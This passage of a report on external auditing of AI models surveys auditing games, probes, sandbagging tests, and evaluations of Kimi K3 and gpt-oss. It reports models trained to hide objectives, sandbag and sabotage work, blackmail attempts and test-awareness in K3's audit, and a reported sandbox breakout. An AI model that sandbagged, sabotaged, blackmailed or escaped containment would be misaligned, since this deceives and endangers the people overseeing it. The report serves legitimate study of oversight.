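At the larger sizes, adding word probabilities improved the probe's score about as much as tripling the number of transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts and the probabilities, the probe scored 0.87, about the same as with 3,000 transcripts of text alone.

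Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for a missing hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Adding the other five layers raised the score by only about 0.01 in total, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 at any access level.

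Most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. This is encouraging for negotiated access, because a developer might be able to provide that benefit through an interface that returns that layer's activations and keeps the weights private.

The averages hide large differences between models, however. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.88) did better than 100 transcripts with one (0.85), so more data made up for less access. On Qwen, the 100 transcripts with a hidden layer did much better, 0.98 against 0.88. An access requirement based on tests of one model could easily be wrong for another.

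The trained probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie. In these, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has announced a harmful purpose, picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or contradicts its usual description of itself. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For the deliberately changed answers, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

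Deeper access sometimes made these results worse. On the changed answers, the Llama and Mistral probes did best with word probabilities and got worse as hidden layers were added. More training data also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever the probe used hidden layers, though it helped for some combinations of model and lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, rather than lying in general. If so, the 0.98 overstates what an auditor could expect, because a model that deceives people in real use usually won't have a system prompt telling it to. The auditor also wouldn't have thousands of transcripts with the lies already marked.

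Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditing rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, rather than access alone. That seems right, although three tasks are too few to determine how much of each the rules should require.

The language-model experiment was possible only because all four sets of weights were public. The researchers downloaded the models from Hugging Face and replayed the transcripts through them to record the hidden layers, which customers of a closed model can't do. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, so no comparable curves exist for them.

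### The auditing game

A probe is trained to detect one fault, but human auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so they have to form hunches and use them to choose the next test. Researchers study this work through auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams investigate without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 for the paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective, including one with access to the weights and training data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

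The result is often cited in favour of deeper access, and it does suggest that such access helps. But only one team was limited to the API, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. The better-equipped team also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the weights alone. Most open-weight releases include only the weights.

Unlike a person, an AI agent can play the same game repeatedly, because it can start each attempt without knowing the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described repeating the game with an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and the rate rose to 42% when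 many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning, so it is harder to credit the human teams' success to the weights alone. Anthropic cautions that it had used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results. It also notes that the agent sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't.

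Outsiders can now repeat the exercise. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

### When black-box tools did better

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that deeper access doesn't always improve an audit. A single auditing game involves one model with one fault, so the researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours that included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

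An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if one matched the planted behaviour. With only the tools a chat interface offers, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box. One gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the third supplies the opening words of its answer. When a second AI model generated varied prompts for these tools, the success rates were 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

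White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool altered the activations to make the models more honest, but the agent did much worse with it (22.3% overall) because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

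Deeper access helped in some individual cases. On one version of the model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised this to eight, and another that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. Only a black-box tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. When the agent had this model write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

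Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to gather useful evidence or to interpret it correctly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used the raw-text tool without help, it never tried. In other cases, a white-box tool pointed towards the planted behaviour, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and much stronger models are now available, so later agents may learn more from the same internals.

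All the best tools need control over the exact text that enters the model, which a chat product doesn't allow, so these results don't support ordinary public access. Anyone with a downloaded copy has that control, but an API customer has it only if the provider permits it. *AuditBench* is instead evidence against the assumption that auditors who can see a model's internals will know what to do with them.

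### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

Training a model during an audit is another form of deep access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested its value separately in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead evaluators to pass a dangerous model as harmless. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A team of three or four auditors had to identify those two models.

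At first, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. They were then allowed to train the models as well, and after another 80 person-hours they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

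Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may need only the higher score.

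The improvement from one correct answer to two is weak evidence because Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors, which had already spent a long time on the same models. The opposing team had also trained its models specifically to defeat the auditors. Accidental faults might be easier to find, though a model that hides an ability to serve its own goals could be harder to catch.

Auditors have done far better against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which sorted all five correctly within two hours,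 based on their behaviour. The researcher was essential because the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

The auditor in that experiment worked at Anthropic and knew what its internal tasks looked like. This probably helped, since the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's work and on some other coding tasks. An outsider with the weights but no knowledge of the company might not have thought to test them on those tasks.

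In all of these experiments, the fault was in the model or in the answers a developer passed on. Nobody has yet planted a fault in a company's procedures and compared how well evaluators find it with and without access to staff and records. The case for embedded evaluators depends heavily on procedural faults, and so far the evidence for it comes from investigations inside real companies.

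## Case reports: outside tests of open-weight models

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew what was wrong with a model because they had introduced the fault themselves. Evaluators of a newly released model have no list of known faults to check their findings against, and they work with whatever access they can get in the weeks around the launch.

Several recent cases involve Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi models have been among the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its results 36 days later, on December 12. One test measured how much the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (CAISI, 2025).

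The outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5 took longer to appear. Moonshot released the model in January 2026, when, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it matched or beat every other model at searching and browsing the web. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* in April, so people were using the model for at least two months without that evaluation. Agarwal (2026) cites the evaluation in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* as earlier work on the same family of models.

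### Kimi K3: results before the weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the next major model in the series, on July 16, 2026. It was at first available only as a hosted product, and Moonshot promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

Open publication can't explain the speed, because nobody could download the weights yet. The institutes say they ran only some of their tests because of K3's "hosting setup", which suggests that they used a copy running on someone else's machines. They don't name the host or say whether they had more access than paying customers. AISI's plans also suggest that it used a hosted copy, since it had said earlier in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that it would run its usual tests for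 open-weight models on K3 once the weights were public. The quick assessment was therefore probably a black-box test of a hosted model, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that open weights make evaluation fast.

The institutes tested whether K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the test's most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of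 the 41 tasks.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

That single success is easy to overrate because the simulated network has no defenders and triggering an alert has no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

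For the comparison, the institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Anyone with the equipment can now run ExploitBench on K3, but repeating the tests of the American models would require the cooperation of the several companies that make them.

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. The institutes updated their page on August 12 but still described the results as preliminary, and by late November AISI had not listed a fuller test of K3's capabilities on its blog. Others tested the model after the weights came out. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests. In November, the developers of a rival family of open models compared K3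 with their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that they tested it on 88 sets of safety questions, with more than 16,000 scored answers, and on tasks in which it acted as an agent.

### A one-person audit of Kimi K3

The government institutes had measured what K3 could do. Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research, which publishes independent safety audits, wanted to know how the model tended to behave. Agarwal published the *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* on August 10, 25 days after the model launched and 14 days after its weights came out.

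The audit used two hosted versions of K3 and no white-box methods. Moonshot ran one, which reasoned before answering and used the company's filter. The inference provider Together ran the other from the published weights, with reasoning turned off and no such filter. Agarwal also tested three other models for comparison and used AI models to grade many of the answers.

In one published scenario, the model plays an agent that has an opportunity to blackmail someone. K3 attempted blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's version and 22% to 26% on Together's, depending on the grader. In two related scenarios, it never leaked information or let someone die. On a test of honesty under pressure, it scored 0.94 on Moonshot's version and 0.51 on Together's. When asked to persuade users on topics related to undermining human control, it tried in 7% of cases on Moonshot's version and 95% on Together's.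 These results support Agarwal's main conclusion that a single score for a model like K3 is misleading, although they can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the reasoning.

Together's version refused 4% of harmless requests and 86.5% of unsafe ones, which Agarwal considers well calibrated. K3 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) about as well as GPT-4o. It correctly answered 88.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous biology, slightly more than any comparison model.

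K3 often recognised the test, which is the most awkward finding for other evaluators. Agarwal read 100 of its responses by hand and judged that K3 had recognised the test in all of them. Two AI graders counted 93 and 73. K3 named Anthropic in 53 responses and quoted "agentic misalignment", the name of the published test, in 42. A model that recognises a blackmail test may behave better because of it, so the 4% is hard to interpret. However, the audit's summary overstates this awareness by calling it "near-universal", since K3 recognised the leaking scenario in only 36% of runs on Together's version.

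Agarwal's openness makes the audit easier to check than most, but the public record is incomplete. Agarwal describes all the audit's logs as public, then acknowledges that the repository lacks K3's answers to individual questions in the two knowledge tests. Readers can recheck those scores for the comparison models but not for K3. They could rerun the questions on K3 if someone still has the weights and uses the same settings.

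Agarwal didn't need Moonshot's approval for the audit. On August 6, four days before publication, Agarwal invited the company to respond and promised to add any reply word for word. The audit also used OpenAI's models for comparison and grading, and OpenAI revoked the account's API key for prohibited biological use after the biology questions passed through it. Agarwal says this did not affect the results, but an audit of an open model can depend on closed models, whose owners can cut off the auditor's access.

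### gpt-oss: a review before release

OpenAI brought in outsiders before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, while it could still change its plans. Before the release, it tested whether further training could bring the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

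In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Even with this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High capability threshold. On some biology tests, gpt-oss did slightly better than other open-weight models, but those models hadn't received the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

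METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this work. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers who did the work. Of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

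Some of OpenAI's changes were significant. METR (2025) had asked for further checks on a biology test that was important to the conclusion. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data closer to what the test measured and explained more clearly the kind of attacker it had in mind.

But OpenAI set narrow limits on the review. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, but only if the recommendations concerned catastrophic risks and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. The first transcripts OpenAI shared came from a different model, o4-mini. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether publishing its weights was a good idea.

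METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would put a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them. This is a serious gap, because the exercise was meant to establish whether gpt-oss reached the High category. The reviewers could check how OpenAI had measured the model's abilities, but not how close the results came to the threshold.

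SecureBio went beyond reviewing methods and tested a version of the model that OpenAI had trained for misuse. It used automated tests, longer design tasks and attempts by its own staff to get dangerous help. On the four automated tests that Wallace and colleagues report, the model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing enabled. Two newer open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself.

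OpenAI didn't publish the versions it had trained for misuse, so anyone who wanted to check its results after the release would have had to redo the training.

### Permission and publication

METR published its account of the review on October 23, 79 days after the release. Like OpenAI's other assessors, it needed the company's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR had used those differences to describe how OpenAI responded to its request for clear thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

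Evaluators of open-weight models need no such approval, and other teams can repeat their work on the same model. They can also test a model without using the developer's service, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July analysis. Tse and colleagues expect open release to bring in civil society groups, regulators and companies that build on the models as evaluators, as well as academic researchers. The Kimi K3 tests fit that expectation fairly well, since they came from two governments, a one-person audit, a security firm and the developers of a competing model.

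Some of these tests were also cheap for government work. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt with one of Anthropic's Opus models cost about $85.

But open weights don't remove every legal worry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. Some even create legal or technical obstacles to testing their systems' safeguards. An evaluator who has the model on their own machine may therefore still want legal advice before publishing.

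Neither the government assessment of K3 nor Agarwal's audit of it used white-box access, which is the main thing an open-weight release adds for an evaluator. An AISI study published on October 26 better shows what the weights make possible. It examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that the removal worked well and left other abilities largely intact, but that fine-tuning could undo its effect in some cases.

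### Testing before the weights are out

The main drawback of relying on open weights for outside testing is that results often come after the model is released, which can't be undone. By then, anyone can download the model and, in many cases, easily remove its refusals.

Moonshot has recently been launching hosted versions of its models before publishing the weights, which leaves a short gap for outside tests. With K3 the gap was 11 days. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the next model launched on October 23. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability and promised to publish the weights by November 4.

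Before the weights were public, customers could already have run many of the same tests through the model's API. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore goes too far in objecting that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the release. But customers couldn't train the model further to see whether the hacking ability came back. That test matters most for a safeguard of this kind, and outsiders can't run it until the weights are public unless the developer gives them early access.

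AISI published its own results for the new model on December 8, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), at least a week after the weights became public. The table compares the timing of the cases that have dates.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Model available | Weights public | Findings published | Delay from availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | METR (review of methods) | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | October 23, 2025 | 79 days, but the review took place before release |
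| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yong, Mahajan and colleagues | January 2026 | January 2026 | April 2026 | Two to four months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| Kimi K3 | Agarwal | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 25 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | October 23, 2026 | November 2026 | December 8, 2026 | 46 days |

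Only the first K3 assessment made independent test results public before the weights were released, and it left Moonshot four days to respond. The 11-day hosted period included about seven working days, far fewer than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for their lowest level of access. A longer hosted period would help, especially if the developer also let a few evaluators fine-tune the model during that time. The start of an open-weight release would then depend on negotiated access, as it did with gpt-oss.

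### How far open models trail closed ones

Open weights let outsiders study only the models that developers choose to publish, and the strongest models have been closed. AISI has made the most direct recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. It takes an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well on the same cyber tests, and counts the months between their releases.

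In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

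The December results suggest that open-weight and closed models have both improved while the gap between them has stayed about the same. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro launched in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published in November, about five months after.

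These figures apply to cyberattacks and may not hold for biology, persuasion or deception. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But even a four-month delay matters for auditing. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Evaluators who relied on open weights had no model with comparable abilities to examine at the time.

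AISI measures the time between public releases, so its figures leave out the time a closed model is used inside the company before launch. Nardo guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. If that is right, and the gap in cyber ability is typical, the best model outsiders can download is seven to thirteen months behind what leading companies' staff are using.

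## Technical measurements and pilots: the infrastructure each route requires

Evaluators who want to study an open-weight model in depth have to find somewhere to run it. As with Llama 3.1, the main obstacle is memory. A simple formula gives the minimum needed to hold the weights, counting each weight as one parameter:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Holding them requires at least 25 80-gigabyte H100 processors at 16 bits, or 7 at 4 bits, not counting working memory.

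Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is nearly three times that size. Its page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5,600 gigabytes and require 70 processors at 16 bits per parameter, or 1,400 gigabytes and 18 processors at 4 bits.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters, and engineers outside Moonshot have been running it since July. According to Nvidia's description of the model, Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the compressed weights are the official version, not a degraded copy. They took up 1,561 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them. The extra 161 gigabytes, which are partly scaling factors that the format stores for each block of weights, raise the minimum from 18 processors to 20.

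K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the calculation much faster. Using fewer experts normally saves no memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Spheron (2026), which rents out processors, runs K3 on either 32 H100s or eight of the newer B300s. On November 12, 2026, it charged $70.40 an hour for the H100s and $53.92 for the B300s. These are spot prices, which are discounted because the seller can take the machines back at short notice. At the B300 price, running K3 around the clock for four weeks, roughly the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for their lower access levels, would cost about $36,000. Buying 32 H100s at the early 2025 price of $25,000 each would cost $800,000. Before the weights came out, Northflank (2026) reported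 that Moonshot recommended 64 or more processors, but that advice probably suits companies with many simultaneous customers better than it suits an evaluator.

Someone also has to get the software working. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes spreading the model over two machines with eight processors each. The model ran on SGLang, but vLLM, another program for running models, hit a memory bug while loading the weights, even though vLLM's own instructions, *Kimi K3* (2026), list the same type of processor as verified. An experienced engineer can switch programs, but a small group without one could lose days of rented computer time.

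These figures cover only running the model. Fine-tuning, which evaluators need for estimating worst-case misuse, can take far more memory. A standard way of training every weight uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the processors also store gradients and other running totals. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is 44,800 gigabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. Evaluators can avoid most of the extra memory use by training only a small set of added weights. But if they fail to bring out a dangerous ability that way, a well-funded attacker who trains the whole model might still succeed.

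### Paying for answers instead of machines

An evaluator can avoid most of this work by using an inference provider. In July, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 through its own API, according to Northflank. An hour's rent for the eight B300s would therefore buy about 3.6 million output tokens, enough for many black-box tests.

However, the evaluator gives up control over how the model runs. A provider can compress the weights, filter prompts, add its own system prompt or limit the length of answers. Even two honest providers can run different weights under the same model name. For example, Nvidia (2026) released its own recompressed copy of K3 for inference providers on August 14, so a customer who orders "Kimi K3" could get either that copy or Moonshot's original.

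*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared providers of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among them. Of the 29 providers AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek V3 or R1. Their listed prices tended to be close, but providers differed more in speed, in how much text the model could take in, and in how they handled errors. Some returned an empty error message or the wrong error code. An evaluation script that counts empty answers as refusals could therefore make a model look safer when the provider's service was failing.

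Li and colleagues work for AI Ping's parent company, which benefits if customers believe the choice of provider matters. They also didn't establish whether each provider was running the exact published weights, so their results are better evidence of variation in the service than in the model.

Safety results can depend heavily on who hosts the model. In Agarwal's audit of K3, Moonshot's hosted version appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests, compared with 4% for Together's. Agarwal attributes the difference to Moonshot's filter, which returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts and to 93% of the multiple-choice biology questions. Without the filter, K3 answered 89% of the biology questions correctly, but an evaluator who tested only Moonshot's version might have concluded that it was useless for biology.

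The audit had the same problem with a closed model. A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions Agarwal asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model scored 26% overall but 65% on the questions that got through. Only the developer of a closed model can provide the missing answers.

The hosting setup can also limit which tests evaluators can run, as it did for UK AISI and CAISI with K3.

Evaluators also have to trust the provider with their questions, because private test questions lose much of their value if they leak. Many providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they don't keep customers' requests. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software follows this policy. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some of them involving requests that should have had this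 protection. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, then removed 125 of their services from its zero-retention list. Evaluators who run a downloaded copy of a model on their own machines avoid this risk.

### Checking which model answered

A dishonest provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect this, because reading the answers is a poor way to catch it. If the model has open weights, the evaluator can run the real model and check whether it could plausibly have produced the provider's answers.

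*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one of the most thorough of these tests. It uses surprisal, which is high when the model gave a token a low probability. The evaluator feeds each answer through their own copy of the model and calculates a score:

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²

Here *s* is the surprisal of each token in the answer, *H* is the average surprisal expected under the claimed model at that point, and *σ²* is the variance, which measures how much the surprisal would normally fluctuate. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be near zero. A score above 3 suggests that a different model wrote it.

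But honest providers also change how surprising the answers are, for example by choosing different temperatures, which control how often a model picks less likely words. These choices shift all the answers together, while an occasional substitute produces a few odd ones. So the test finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

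*API-TAIL* applied the test to providers of two fairly small models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. On 26 services that ran the models in an ordinary way, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. *API-TAIL* also simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When about 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test caught the cheating at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The substitute there was the previous version of Qwen, running on its developer's own platform with default settings.

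*API-TAIL* classified 36 services and excluded ten of them because they used weights compressed to about 4 bits, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. None of these practices is necessarily dishonest, but each could change the result of a safety test.

Other tests also miss compression fairly often. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried to detect compressed copies of three models from their answers to maths questions. Its test detected the 4-bit copies between 30% and 53% of the time and the 8-bit copies between 5% and 25% of the time. Tests can also be too sensitive. A rival test in the same paper flagged one provider every time because the provider's answers were missing a space at the start.

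An evaluator can learn little about the cause from an alarm. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone changed it deliberately. A provider may also switch machines or settings from one hour to the next, so a service that passes a check could behave differently soon afterwards. Evaluators can reduce this risk by repeating the checks throughout their tests rather than running them only at the start.

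One *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a single processor, because the audited models are small. To check a provider of K3 in the same way, an evaluator would have to load all 1,561 gigabytes of the model. Evaluators pay providers to avoid that expense, so it would make more sense for one well-equipped organisation to check the main providers regularly and publish the results.

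With closed models, outsiders have no copy to compare a service against. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests whether a service picks the same tools as the claimed model, suggests using the developer's official API as the reference. This comparison can expose dishonest resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from the official model on maths and science questions. But the comparison can't show whether the developer's own API is serving the model the developer claims.

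### Shared machines for researchers

Shared facilities can give researchers white-box access to large models without each of them renting a cluster. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project funded by the US National Science Foundation, loads open-weight models onto shared processors. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, sends it to the facility and gets back the results. Many people can use the same loaded copy, so each needs only a small share of the machine time.

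Users of such a facility depend on its staff to load the model they want to study. A public supercomputer gives them more freedom, including the ability to fine-tune models, but they have to apply for time on it. The main problem for evaluators is the lack of guaranteed access at short notice, not a lack of capacity. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia processors, so a model as large as K3 would occupy less than 1% of it. But even a two-week wait for approval would have been longer than the 11 days between K3's launch and the publication of its weights.

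### What developers of closed models have to protect

The developer of a closed model already has the machines, so the engineering problem is letting outsiders use them safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the report in May with support from Google. The report covers only closed models and draws on the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation organisations and governments.

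The report describes seven kinds of security risk:

- someone steals the model, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on its answers
- someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model
- someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor
- someone gets past its safeguards
- sensitive information leaks by accident
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login details
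- an evaluator's access stays open after it should have ended

Several of these risks don't require white-box access. An attacker with a stolen password can misuse an ordinary API account, and anyone who can send enough queries can try to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues therefore reject the view that black-box access is safe and white-box access is dangerous. They recommend matching the protections to the test, for example by giving evaluators only the access they need and setting an end date.

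There is little evidence that evaluators themselves cause such harm. The report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of its examples come from other settings, such as a theft of login tokens from a customer-service chatbot. In its most relevant case, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong reason to keep a closed model on machines the developer trusts, even when the evaluators are trustworthy.

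Hurel and colleagues also want the field to adopt a common vocabulary. Their own report uses Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, but places the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, whereas the original paper includes both in AL1. Without a common vocabulary, a developer and an evaluator could sign an agreement for "AL1 access" and expect different things from it.

### Private tests on private weights

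Sometimes the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal the questions. This is common in tests for dangerous biology or cyber abilities, where the questions may be sensitive.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. It allows the two sides to run a test without showing each other their secrets:

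1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and output only the scores. Both can inspect the code.
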